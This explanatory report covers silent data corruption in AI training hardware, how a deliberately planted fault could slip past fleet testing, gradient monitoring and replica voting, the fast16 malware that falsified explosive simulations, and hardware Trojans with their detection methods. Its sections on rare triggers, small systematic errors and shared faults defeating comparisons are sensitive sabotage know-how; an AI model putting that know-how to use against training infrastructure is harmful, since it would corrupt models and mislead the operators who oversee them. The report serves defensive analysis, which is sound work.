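# Silent data corruption screening and deliberate hardware faults in AI training

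## Silent corruption, the training step and deliberate faults

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without signalling an error. For example, a chip might multiply two numbers and return the wrong product, which the program then uses. Meta and Google both described such chips in 2021, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has since reported them in the clusters where it trains its AI models. Large operators now look for these chips by running test computations on their machines, watching training runs for odd behaviour, and repeating suspicious calculations. When something has gone wrong, they return to a saved copy of the model.

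Operators built these practices for natural faults, which come from manufacturing defects, ageing or radiation. A person could also deliberately put a fault into a chip, and would presumably want it to look harmless or produce no errors during tests. Whether the same practices would expose such a fault depends on where a wrong number can enter a training run, and on which features of the fault a saboteur can choose that would otherwise be random.

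### Wrong answers with clean logs

In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues traced files missing from a Facebook database to a single processor core, core 59 of one machine. The software computed each file's size before decompressing it. Core 59 sometimes returned a size of zero, so the software skipped the file. The engineers eventually reduced the problem to one calculation. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup>, which is 156, the core returned 0 every time, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1<sup>52</sup>. The machine's event logs showed no errors. Other wrong results on the same machine were harder to notice. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) lists one in which the core returned 32,809 instead of 26,854.

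Most hardware faults do not end in silent data corruption (SDC). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the four classes into which the Open Compute Project, an industry body, sorts the outcomes. A benign fault leaves the program's output unaffected. A corrected fault is repaired by the hardware. A detected unrecoverable error is flagged by the hardware but cannot be repaired. SDC is the fourth class, a wrong output with no flag. Crashes and detected errors are expensive, but they stop the program and give an engineer somewhere to start. The distinction between SDC and a crash is not always clear, since a silent error early in a program can make correct code crash later.

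Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but they do not catch errors made while computing that data. They store extra bits beside the data, and the usual scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*). If an arithmetic circuit produces a wrong product, the memory stores that product with a valid code. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied defective GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI training) at ByteDance. The memory in those machines had error-correcting codes, and the silent errors did not come from memory.

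Reliability engineers used to worry mainly about soft errors, in which radiation flips a bit once and leaves the chip undamaged. In a 2025 account of hardware faults in its AI systems, Meta put soft errors at about one fault per million devices and silent corruptions at about one per thousand. Dixit and colleagues had earlier reported a similar rate, with hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Meta gives no time period for its figure, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about sixteen faulty ones.

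Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on a cluster of that size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training and attributes six of them, 1.4%, to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, close to Google's estimate of one SDC event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The count leaves out corruption that nobody noticed or that didn't interrupt the job, so six is more likely too low than too high, even though the paper lists silent corruption as a suspected rather than confirmed hardware problem.

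Dixit and colleagues list causes of silent corruption from every stage of a chip's life: design flaws that appear only in rare circumstances, imperfect manufacture, weak transistors that fail in the first weeks or months, gradual degradation, and final wear-out. Factory testing removes many bad chips before sale, so the ones that reach a data centre are those the tests missed. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, call such processor cores "mercurial" and note that the only symptom is often a wrong result.

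### One training step

Training a large model means repeating one procedure, the training step, many thousands of times. The machines form replicas, groups that hold copies of the same model and work on different data. In one Llama 3 configuration, 16,000 GPUs made up 128 such groups. A step goes like this:

1. **Forward pass.** Each replica runs its share of the text through the layers of the model, mostly as matrix multiplications. Engineers call the intermediate results activations.
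2. **Loss.** The replica compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a number that measures the model's error.
3. **Backward pass.** Going from the last layer back to the first, the replica computes a gradient, which gives for every weight in the model the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed.
4. **Averaging.** The replicas exchange gradients and all receive the mean, $g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$, where $N$ is the number of replicas.
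5. **Clipping.** The software computes the gradient norm $\|g\|$, the overall size of the update signal. If it exceeds a limit $c$, the software multiplies the whole gradient by $c/\|g\|$. Altenbernd and colleagues used a limit of 1.0.
6. **Update.** The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, adjusts every weight slightly. The usual one, AdamW, also keeps running averages of past gradients. All replicas make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical.
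7. **Checkpoint.** Every so often the system saves the weights and the optimiser's averages, so that training can restart from there.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent GPU faults at three of the points where a wrong number can enter the training step. A wrong activation in the forward pass affects every later layer, and through them the loss and the gradients. A wrong input gradient, the signal that the backward pass sends from one layer to the layer before it, corrupts the gradients of all the earlier layers. A wrong weight gradient affects only the weights it belongs to. Tyagi and colleagues found this kind the least harmful, and they explain that the optimiser's running averages smooth out the error and that averaging across replicas divides it by $N$. They describe the other two kinds as spreading without attenuation. This is true inside the faulty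 replica. Its gradients are still averaged with those of the other replicas, but by then one wrong number may have affected many of them.

Averaging gradients shrinks an error but spreads it to every replica. If one replica's gradient is off by $e$, the mean over $N$ replicas is off by only $e/N$, which with 128 replicas is less than one per cent of $e$. But every replica then applies that mean, so their copies of the model are all wrong in exactly the same way. Comparing the replicas' weights after the step will therefore not reveal the error. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal to compare weights has this weakness. The next checkpoint saves the corrupted weights, so restarting from it brings the error back.

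Clipping does not remove the error either. Suppose a healthy averaged gradient has a norm of 1, and a fault adds an error of 1,000 to one of its entries. Clipping the norm at 1.0 divides every entry by about 1,000. The optimiser then receives a gradient of normal size that consists almost entirely of the error, with the useful signal reduced to about a thousandth of its original size. The fault is visible only in the norm before clipping.

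### What one wrong bit does to a number

How large an error is depends partly on how the chip writes numbers down. Much of the arithmetic in training uses bfloat16, a format with 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and seven for the mantissa, which holds the digits. For ordinary values the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{128}\right)$$

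where $s$ is the sign bit and $E$ and $M$ are the exponent and mantissa read as whole numbers. Take 0.01171875, a plausible size for a gradient entry. It is $1.5 \times 2^{-7}$, so $E$ is 120 and $M$ is 64, and the bits are 0 01111000 1000000. Flipping one of them gives the following.

| Bit flipped | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | about 4 × 10<sup>36</sup> | multiplied by 2<sup>128</sup> |
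| Exponent bit worth 8 (1 to 0) | about 0.000046 | divided by 256 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 0.0234375 | doubled |
| Highest mantissa bit (1 to 0) | 0.0078125 | one third smaller |
| Lowest mantissa bit (0 to 1) | about 0.01178 | half a per cent larger |

The exponent rows follow a rule for bfloat16 from *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026): flipping exponent bit $j$ multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so a flip is more likely to increase their magnitude. Gradients are often small, so they are more exposed to this kind of error.

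Averaging over 128 replicas shrinks the half-per-cent error to far below the ordinary variation between batches of text, but it doesn't usefully reduce an error of 10<sup>36</sup>. A flip can also produce "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. An exponent of all ones is reserved for infinity and NaN, and flipping the highest exponent bit of 1.5 produces a NaN. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is itself a NaN, so, as Meta describes, it can spread through the whole cluster and halt the job. Wrong gradients that stay within the normal range don't halt the job. The replicas exchange them as if they were correct, and Meta warns that the effects can take weeks or months to show.

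Real faults often do more than flip a single bit. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a detailed circuit model of a data-centre GPU and examined roughly 600 million corrupted values. About half had become zero, and only 1.01% were infinities or NaNs. Among the remaining flips, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, and exponent bits were affected least. The top row of the table is therefore an extreme case, and checking only for NaNs and infinities would miss nearly all the corrupted values in that simulation.

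### Faults that somebody made

In this report, a deliberate fault is one that someone designed into hardware or induced in it to corrupt its results. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard classification of computer faults, uses "deliberate" more broadly, to include bad decisions made without intent to harm, such as a risky design shortcut. It calls faults that someone introduces to do harm "malicious" and faults that arise without any human participation "natural".

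Several kinds of people could introduce a deliberate fault. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) names three on the manufacturing side: an outside firm that sells ready-made circuit designs to chip designers, an insider at the design house, and the foundry that fabricates the chip. They would add a hardware Trojan, which *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) defines as a malicious change to the circuit, consisting of a trigger and a payload. After the sale, a fault could come from the supplier of firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, or from anyone with physical access to the machine. Avižienis and colleagues mention power fluctuations, radiation and heat as ways of causing faults on purpose, and give the example of someone warming memory chips with a hairdryer. The designer of a circuit block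 could affect every chip that contains it, whereas someone with a hairdryer could affect only the machine in front of them.

### Timing, size and spread

An adversary can choose three things about a fault: when it acts, how large its errors are, and how many machines share it.

**Timing.** Natural faults are not always active either. Core 59 failed on one exponent and worked on the next, and Meta reports that silent errors depend on the data, voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age of the device. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) likewise attributes most corruption in large training runs to latent defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress. But the condition that triggers a natural defect is unrelated to any test plan, so an operator who tests with varied inputs has some chance of hitting it, and more testing raises that chance.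 The maker of a deliberate fault can choose a trigger that the tests never produce.

Natural faults in data centres are already hard to find because only chips that passed the factory's tests get there. But those chips were not selected to pass tests that an operator adds later. When Meta's engineers added the core 59 calculation to their regular testing, it flagged more machines. A saboteur who knew about the new test could have designed a fault that it would miss.

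The size of the errors from a natural fault depends on how the circuit is broken. Some errors are huge, some vanish, and a defect that produces mostly small errors may occasionally produce one large enough to reveal it. An adversary could keep every error within the range of ordinary training noise. Each step would then have a weaker effect, and random small errors would largely cancel out, but errors that consistently lean one way could accumulate. In some simulated runs by Tyagi and colleagues, small systematic errors in the backward pass pulled the model's weights steadily away from those of a healthy run while the loss curve looked the same. Those runs imitated natural defects, so nobody chose the size of the errors. Such drift is also not yet useful as sabotage, since a model with different weights may be nearly as good, and steering the drift towards a particular harm would presumably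 take much more control.

**Spread.** A natural fault normally affects one device. Tyagi and colleagues assume at most one faulty GPU per training run, and any defence that compares machines relies on a similar assumption, because it needs a healthy machine for comparison. The further machines that failed Meta's test suggest that natural defects can resemble each other, but a whole fleet is unlikely to develop the same defect at once. A design fault could be in every chip of a given chip model. If it gives the same wrong answer on every machine being compared, it is a common fault and the comparison does not detect it.

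The effect of a fault on the mean gradient also depends on how many replicas share it. An error $e$ on one of $N$ replicas shifts the mean by $e/N$. Independent random errors of typical size $e$ on all $N$ replicas shift it by about $e/\sqrt{N}$, because they partly cancel. If all the replicas have an error $e$ in the same direction, the mean shifts by the full $e$. A widely shared fault can therefore be much smaller on each machine and still do the same damage, but there are also more machines on which someone could find it.

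A deliberate fault that acts rarely, makes small errors and affects only one GPU would be very hard to catch, but it would also be mostly harmless.

### Two meanings of "expose"

Exposing a faulty device can mean finding and removing it, or recognising that someone deliberately made it faulty. Operators have good reason to concentrate on removal. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance training job on around 10,000 GPUs in which the loss and the gradient norm spiked. The spikes disappeared after the operators removed a GPU and resumed the job. The operators did not need to know why the GPU was faulty, and the same steps would have worked if the fault had been deliberate.

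A wrong result looks the same whether a worn transistor or a planted circuit caused it. Evidence of intent would probably have to come from a physical examination of the chip, or from a pattern, such as the same rare failure in many devices from one source. Even the physical evidence can be inconclusive. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* notes that natural variation between chips helps to hide a Trojan added during fabrication. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers faced with a strange training failure suspect the software first and usually consider hardware only after ruling everything else out. They would consider sabotage later still, if at all. Overlooking sabotage may not matter much when the fault is in one machine, but when it is in a whole product line, an operator who removes a bad GPU and blames ageing may well install another with the same fault.

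Operators have four kinds of defence against silent corruption. Fleet testing runs computations with known answers on every machine, during maintenance or alongside live work, as Meta does with its tools Fleetscanner and Ripple. Monitoring tracks numbers that the training run already produces, chiefly the loss and the gradient norm, and raises an alarm when they jump. Deterministic replay repeats a computation under conditions where healthy hardware must give bit-for-bit the same result, so a difference points to a fault. Checksums, which are short numbers computed from a large result, let the software check a calculation during training without repeating all of it.

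## fast16: malware that corrupted calculations on purpose

fast16 is a piece of Windows malware from about 2005 that altered the results of physics simulations while the programs kept running normally. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne and Vitaly Kamluk, a researcher working with the firm, described it publicly in April 2026. It attacked software rather than hardware, and its targets had nothing to do with AI. But its makers faced the same choices of timing, size and spread as anyone planning a deliberate hardware fault.

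### What it did

*fast16* (2026), a report from SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, describes two main parts of the malware. A carrier program copies the malware between machines on a local network. A driver inside the operating system intercepts program files as Windows reads them from disk and changes selected ones in memory. It finds them with 101 rules, each containing a pattern of machine code. Most of the code it inserts only redirects the program, but one block rescales numbers in the program's internal arrays. In an interview for NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, Guerrero-Saade said he had never seen other malware that interfered with high-precision arithmetic.

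SentinelLABS could not tell which calculations the malware targeted. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) reported that it acted only in simulations of high explosives, and that its main mechanisms started only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it reaches 30 only when an implosion device compresses it. The same software is commonly used to simulate car crashes, and an engineer who tested an infected machine with a crash simulation would have got the right answer.

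In one mechanism, the errors also started small. The calculated stress in the material was correct up to the threshold, then fell below its true value by a percentage that grew linearly with density. It would be about 1% too low at a density of 30.3, 5% too low at 31.5 and 10% too low at 33, and would fall to 1% of its true value at 60. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), by the journalist Kim Zetter, the physicist David Albright says that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. Larger reductions were more likely to be noticed. Symantec points out that the malware changed single outputs without changing related values, so an expert might have noticed that they were no longer consistent. Another mechanism immediately cut outputs to a tenth of their normal values, a much more obvious change.

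*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, instead describes changes beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit that build up over many calculations. Symantec's account is more convincing because Symantec identified the target programs and tested how the tampering affected a simulation.

It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded from the false results. Zero Day reports that the malware made the pressure in the uranium look too low, so a working design seemed to fail. In Symantec's test, however, the simulated material compressed more than it should have. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just strange results.

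Repeating a calculation on a clean computer would have exposed the tampering, and SentinelLABS thinks this is why the malware spread. Once the carrier had infected the other machines on the network, repeating the calculation on one of them would give what Guerrero-Saade called "the right wrong answer". Symantec adds that the carrier copied itself only to local addresses, so it was unlikely to turn up elsewhere.

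This protection had gaps. The malware did not install itself on machines where it found any of 18 security products, so those machines would have kept calculating correctly. The errors also grew at different rates in different versions of the simulation software, so an engineer who ran the same job in two versions might have got two different wrong answers.

### Which programs, when, and by whom

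To find the targets, SentinelLABS turned the malware's rules into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. SentinelLABS presented the strongest matches as candidates: LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese structural engineering suite; and MOHID, which models water systems. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published soon afterwards, also describes LS-DYNA as a likely target, but without solid evidence.

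Symantec then confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, which was not one of SentinelLABS's three candidates. It did not confirm PKPM or MOHID, but says some of the patterns could belong to other simulation programs.

Reversemode's analysis supports Symantec's conclusion about uranium. Reversemode found the values 19, 48 and 60 in the malware's settings but could not identify their unit or meaning. If they are densities in grams per cubic centimetre, 19 is the density of ordinary uranium, and 48 and 60 are among the end points that Symantec later reported for the tampering.

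The 2005 date for fast16 is fairly secure. The driver's build date is 19 July 2005 and the carrier's is 30 August 2005. Build dates can be forged, but these fit the other evidence. The carrier spreads on Windows 2000 and XP, the driver does not work on Windows 7 or later, and the target programs are from the same years. Zero Day notes that earlier versions may exist, and that nobody knows when the malware first infected a machine.

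SentinelLABS's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet is weaker. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, was discovered in 2010. But according to Zero Day, it was in Iran by 2007, and its makers had registered internet domains for it in November 2005. Zero Day therefore treats the two as contemporaries. Antiy also objects, correctly, that five years is too long. It further alleges that the timing of SentinelLABS's publication served American psychological warfare against Iran, but a political motive, if there was one, would not change what the code does.

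The best clue to who made fast16 comes from a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. One tool helped NSA operators recognise other hackers' software on a computer they had entered, and included instructions for how to respond. The instruction for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zero Day takes this to mean that the NSA or an ally probably made fast16. That is reasonable, but the entry only shows that the agency knew about the malware and did not want its operators to worry about it.

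SentinelLABS does not attribute fast16 to any country. It infers from old-fashioned Unix markings in the code that its developers were experienced engineers, the kind often found in government or military work. The NSA and the CIA told NPR they had nothing to offer on the subject, and the Israeli military did not reply.

Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme. He cites the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are "certain" it was Iran, which is a stronger claim than Albright's. Some of the public evidence about Iranian weapons modelling, such as a review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), concerns recent studies rather than the years around 2005. For that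 earlier period, Albright points to academic publications that show both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN in use in Iran.

Guerrero-Saade is confident that Iran was the target, partly because nobody knows of similar sabotage against any other country from that period. This is a weak argument, since nobody knew about fast16 either until it was discovered.

### How it came to light

The first public analysis came almost 21 years after the build dates. In October 2017, someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs, so it was available to researchers for the last eight and a half of those years. When SentinelLABS published its report, only one of those antivirus programs flagged the carrier, and with limited confidence.

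Guerrero-Saade had noticed the odd instruction in the leaked NSA tool and found the sample in 2019. The carrier contained a file path ending in fast16, which led to the driver. He could not work out what the driver did, so he put the project aside. In 2026 he wanted a hard problem to test AI models on, and gave this one to Kamluk to supervise. Kamluk first solved it himself, in about two weeks, and then had the models check his work. SentinelOne later turned the investigation into a test for AI models. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of the six model families completed it, both with real errors.

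The discovery of fast16 began with a leaked file name, and no wrong result contributed to it. This does not prove that the malware could escape careful numerical checks, because nobody has reported what checks its victims ran, or even whether it altered a simulation that mattered.

fast16's rules cover up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers running the simulations may have seen anomalies, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, and that the attackers then added support for it. If so, the errors were noticeable, but the engineers misidentified their cause.

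### How far the comparison goes

fast16 does not show that a chip could do the same thing. Because it ran inside the operating system, it could recognise a program from its code and follow the progress of a simulation. A circuit inside a multiplier has access only to the numbers and control signals that reach it, so making it respond to one particular job would probably be much harder.

Malicious software is also easier to find and remove than a malicious change to a circuit. fast16 left files on the disk, and Symantec advises organisations worried about similar malware to list the drivers on their machines and investigate unfamiliar ones. A circuit change would not appear in that list, and reinstalling the operating system would not remove it.

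Training also differs from simulation as a target. Engineers read a simulation's results directly, so one false curve may be enough to mislead them. Nobody reads the individual numbers in a training step, and averaging across replicas shrinks most small errors. fast16's makers also knew which quantity to falsify and in what direction, and that would be much harder to work out for a gradient.

Fast16 is relevant to AI hardware because it shows that numerical errors can be made selective and, at least near the threshold, plausible. An infected machine could pass any test that did not simulate the right kind of explosion. A hardware Trojan with a well-chosen trigger would pose the same problem for testers. But this selectivity took a lot of work. The makers of fast16 needed detailed knowledge of the physics and the software, and they apparently had to keep finding out which version their targets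 were using. AI companies change their training software often, so a saboteur who relied on its details would face similar work, and a circuit would be harder to update than a program.

### Why voting fails against a common fault

The spread of fast16 matters most for defences that compare machines. Suppose three machines do the same calculation and the operator accepts the answer that at least two of them give. Each machine is wrong with probability $p = 0.001$, and the faults are independent. A wrong answer can win only if at least two machines fail:

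$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.000003$$

This is about one calculation in 334,000, compared with one in 1,000 for a single machine. The figure is too pessimistic, because two independently faulty machines would often give different wrong answers. No answer would then have a majority, so the operator would know that something had gone wrong.

Now suppose all three machines share a fault that corrupts one calculation in 1,000. The vote is then wrong as often as a single machine would be, and adding more machines with the same fault would not help. Because the vote is unanimous, the wrong result also looks more trustworthy than it should.

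Faults shared by all three machines can cause most voting errors even when they are rare. If each machine still fails once in 1,000 calculations, but 1% of those failures are shared, the vote can go wrong in about 13 calculations per million, ten from shared faults and three from independent ones.

An average rate like this can be misleading for a deliberate fault with a trigger. The fault might never act in ordinary work but act every time in the calculation the saboteur cares about, and the vote on that calculation would then always be wrong.

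A fault shared by only two of the three machines can be worse in one respect, because the two outvote the healthy one, and an operator who removes whichever machine disagrees will remove the only good one. The disagreement is still useful if the operator investigates all three machines. One clean computer at a site infected with fast16 could have exposed the malware in the same way, if the engineers had taken its answer seriously.

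SDCHunter, ByteDance's tool for finding defective GPUs, has the same weakness when it compares replicas that might share a fault. Comparing against a chip of a different design would help, since that chip is less likely to have the same fault. But different chips often round numbers slightly differently, so the operator has to accept small differences in their results, and a deliberate error could be small enough to be mistaken for one of them.

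## Hardware Trojans and the tests they passed

A hardware Trojan can only do harm if its chip passes the manufacturer's tests. Those tests are good at finding defects, because most defects affect many calculations. Suppose a defect holds one wire in an adder at 0 and makes the sum wrong for half of all possible inputs. A test of ten random inputs would miss that defect only about once in 1,000 attempts. Test engineers do better than random inputs, because their software uses the circuit's design to pick inputs that exercise as many gates as possible.

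### Why tests miss rare triggers

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* why this approach works badly for Trojans. If someone at the factory adds gates to a chip, those gates are missing from the design that the test software uses, so the software chooses no inputs to test them and the tests can trigger the Trojan only by luck.

How much luck they need depends mainly on the length of the trigger. Suppose a Trojan acts when one particular value of $b$ bits appears in the circuit. A random trial produces that value with probability $1/2^b$, so the probability of at least one hit in $n$ trials is

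$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^b}\right)^n \approx 1 - e^{-n/2^b}$$

Meta runs roughly 2.5 billion tests across its fleet in a month. If $n$ is that number, $n/2^b$ is 0.58 for a 32-bit trigger, and the chance of a hit is about 44%. For a 64-bit trigger, the chance is about one in seven billion.

Both figures assume that every trial runs on a chip with the Trojan. If only some of the chips have it, trials on the others are wasted.

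| Share of trials on affected chips | Chance of a hit, 32-bit trigger | Chance of a hit, 64-bit trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 1 in 7.4 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 7.4 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 7.4 quadrillion |

A trial here means a new random value, so the number of trials can differ from the number of tests. If an operator repeats the same 1,000 inputs across 2.5 billion runs, only 1,000 values are tried, and the chance of hitting a 32-bit trigger is one in 4.3 million even if every chip is affected. A single test, however, can contain millions of calculations with different values. A multiplier that performs a billion random multiplications a second would hit a 32-bit trigger about every four seconds, but a 64-bit trigger only about once in 585 years. A tester who varies the inputs can therefore find short triggers, but extra testing hardly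 helps with long ones, since each additional bit doubles the number of trials needed.

### Three Trojans and what they got past

The Trojan that Becker and colleagues first presented in 2013 had no trigger. They altered a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors by changing the electrical properties of some of its transistors, without adding any transistors or wires. The original generator produces unpredictable 128-bit numbers. The altered version they tested had only 32 bits of unpredictability, so someone who knew about the change would have a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing a number, and encryption keys made from such numbers would be weak.

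The numbers looked random to anyone else, and they passed the statistical tests of NIST, the US standards agency. The altered generator also passed its power-up self-test, which uses a fixed input and reduces the output to a 32-bit checksum. Many different outputs share each checksum, so an attacker who knows the test in advance can arrange for a wrong output to produce the correct checksum. The generator had no other functional test to pass, because Intel had left out the usual test connections for security reasons.

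That was a weakness of this self-test. The altered circuit gave wrong outputs for almost any input, so a tester who chose an unpredictable input and compared the full output with the correct answer would have caught it.

Becker and colleagues also expected the change to be almost invisible under a microscope. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that imaging could reveal such changes, though it could require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes this as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large modern chips.

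The A2 Trojan, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues published in 2016, was a tiny analogue circuit in a processor they had manufactured. It acted only after an unlikely sequence of operations, and a varied set of ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off. Later defences include R2D2 (2018), a method for detecting A2 while the chip is running, and *T-TER* (2019), which proposes laying out a chip's wires so that adding such a Trojan would leave visible evidence. T-TER has to be built into the layout before manufacture, so it cannot protect chips already in a data centre.

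In *FINN-Tro* (September 2026), Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut targeted AI hardware by attacking FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained neural network into a circuit for a reconfigurable chip. They altered the tool so that its circuits sometimes changed the network's final scores. The network itself stayed the same, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

FINN's own check compares the circuit's output with the correct output for a single input, and resets the circuit each time. The Trojan acted either on every fifth image or on the fifth image and all later ones, so this check never triggered it. On a real chip, the worst version reduced accuracy from 93% to 10% on handwritten digits and from 84% to 10% on small photographs, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The mildest version reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Speed hardly changed, and power stayed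 within 9 milliwatts of normal.

Ahmed and colleagues leave the evaluation of detection methods to future work, but a slightly longer check would have exposed the versions of the Trojan they built. Five images in a row would have triggered it, and even the mildest version must have changed at least nine answers in every thousand. They point out that an attacker could make the Trojan act less often; the tester would then need more images and wouldn't know how many.

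### Photographing the chip

The most direct way to find a Trojan added at the factory is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team made 40 changes among about 3.4 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up a chip. Another team searched for the changes with an electron microscope and image-matching software. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the changes were made in the design files because the researchers could not alter finished chips. This doesn't affect the comparison, since the chip and the design differ either way.

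The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes: all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The searchers also raised 517 false alarms, few enough to check by hand.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same images with a new method and found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. They rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software misclassified bright spots in the images as parts of the circuit.

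The 2023 team chose its replacements at random, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. Dorschel and colleagues found that some cells with different functions look the same under the microscope. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, most of them made up of a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. To show the danger, they swapped two cells for lookalikes in the layout of a small processor, so that every program ran with full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered processor. Sharper images of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the cells share the same visible pattern.

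Designers can solve this problem, however, by excluding the nine cell types in question. When Dorschel and colleagues did so in their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013% and its timing worsened by 0.047%. An attacker at the factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged there.

Hiding a Trojan from tests makes it easier to find under a microscope, because it requires replacing more cells. The processor Trojan was always on, so it would have become obvious as soon as a program tried to do something forbidden. Dorschel and colleagues note that a rare trigger would have required many more replaced cells.

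Imaging destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample. If every chip of a model has the Trojan, one chip is enough. If one in 1,000 has it, an inspector who destroys ten chips has only a 1% chance of including a bad one. So imaging is most useful against common faults, which comparisons between machines cannot detect.

It is also slow. Puschner and colleagues needed between 23 and 53 hours of microscope time per chip, for areas of about one to two square millimetres. A large data-centre GPU covers about 800 square millimetres, so one microscope would need more than three years to image it at the speed they achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, and the GPU's features are much smaller. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink.

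A nondestructive method is to compare a chip's power consumption with that of a chip known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, this typically misses Trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the whole design. On a GPU with 80 billion transistors, a Trojan would need at least 8 million transistors to be noticeable. The three Trojans described above were far smaller.

### Checking the design before manufacture

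If a Trojan was already in the design, comparing photographs of the chip with the design won't reveal it. Engineers then have to search the netlist, the complete list of a circuit's gates and the connections between them. Much recent work uses machine learning for this.

In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to classify each wire in a circuit as clean or as part of a Trojan. On 16 small public benchmark circuits, it correctly identified about 98% of the Trojan wires and about 98% of the clean ones. Most of the false alarms were in the smallest circuits, so the rate on a large chip might be lower. But even one false alarm per 1,000 wires would mean a million false alarms on a chip with a billion wires.

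*ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) covers much larger designs, the largest with 9.87 million nodes, or simplified gates. Its software ranks the nodes by how unusual their connections are, and needs neither a clean copy of the design nor examples of Trojans. On average, the top 10% of the ranking contained 60% of the Trojan nodes. On the largest design, it contained 90% of them (154 of 171).

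That is a good result for the ranking, but the top 10% of the largest design is still almost a million nodes. An engineer might need to recognise only one of the 154 to uncover the whole Trojan, but would have to find it among all the other nodes. Popryho and colleagues say modern chips have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates, so the lists for those chips would be much longer. Their method also doesn't cover analogue or transistor-level changes, so it would not apply to A2 or to the altered random number generator.

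AI systems can also review a design more as an engineer would. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated workflow, based on language models, that examined one module of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator and found that the module forwards requests without checking whether the sender has permission. This was a missing safeguard rather than a Trojan, and it may be harmless if another part of the chip checks permissions. A Trojan would be harder to find this way because its designer would try to make it look like ordinary logic.

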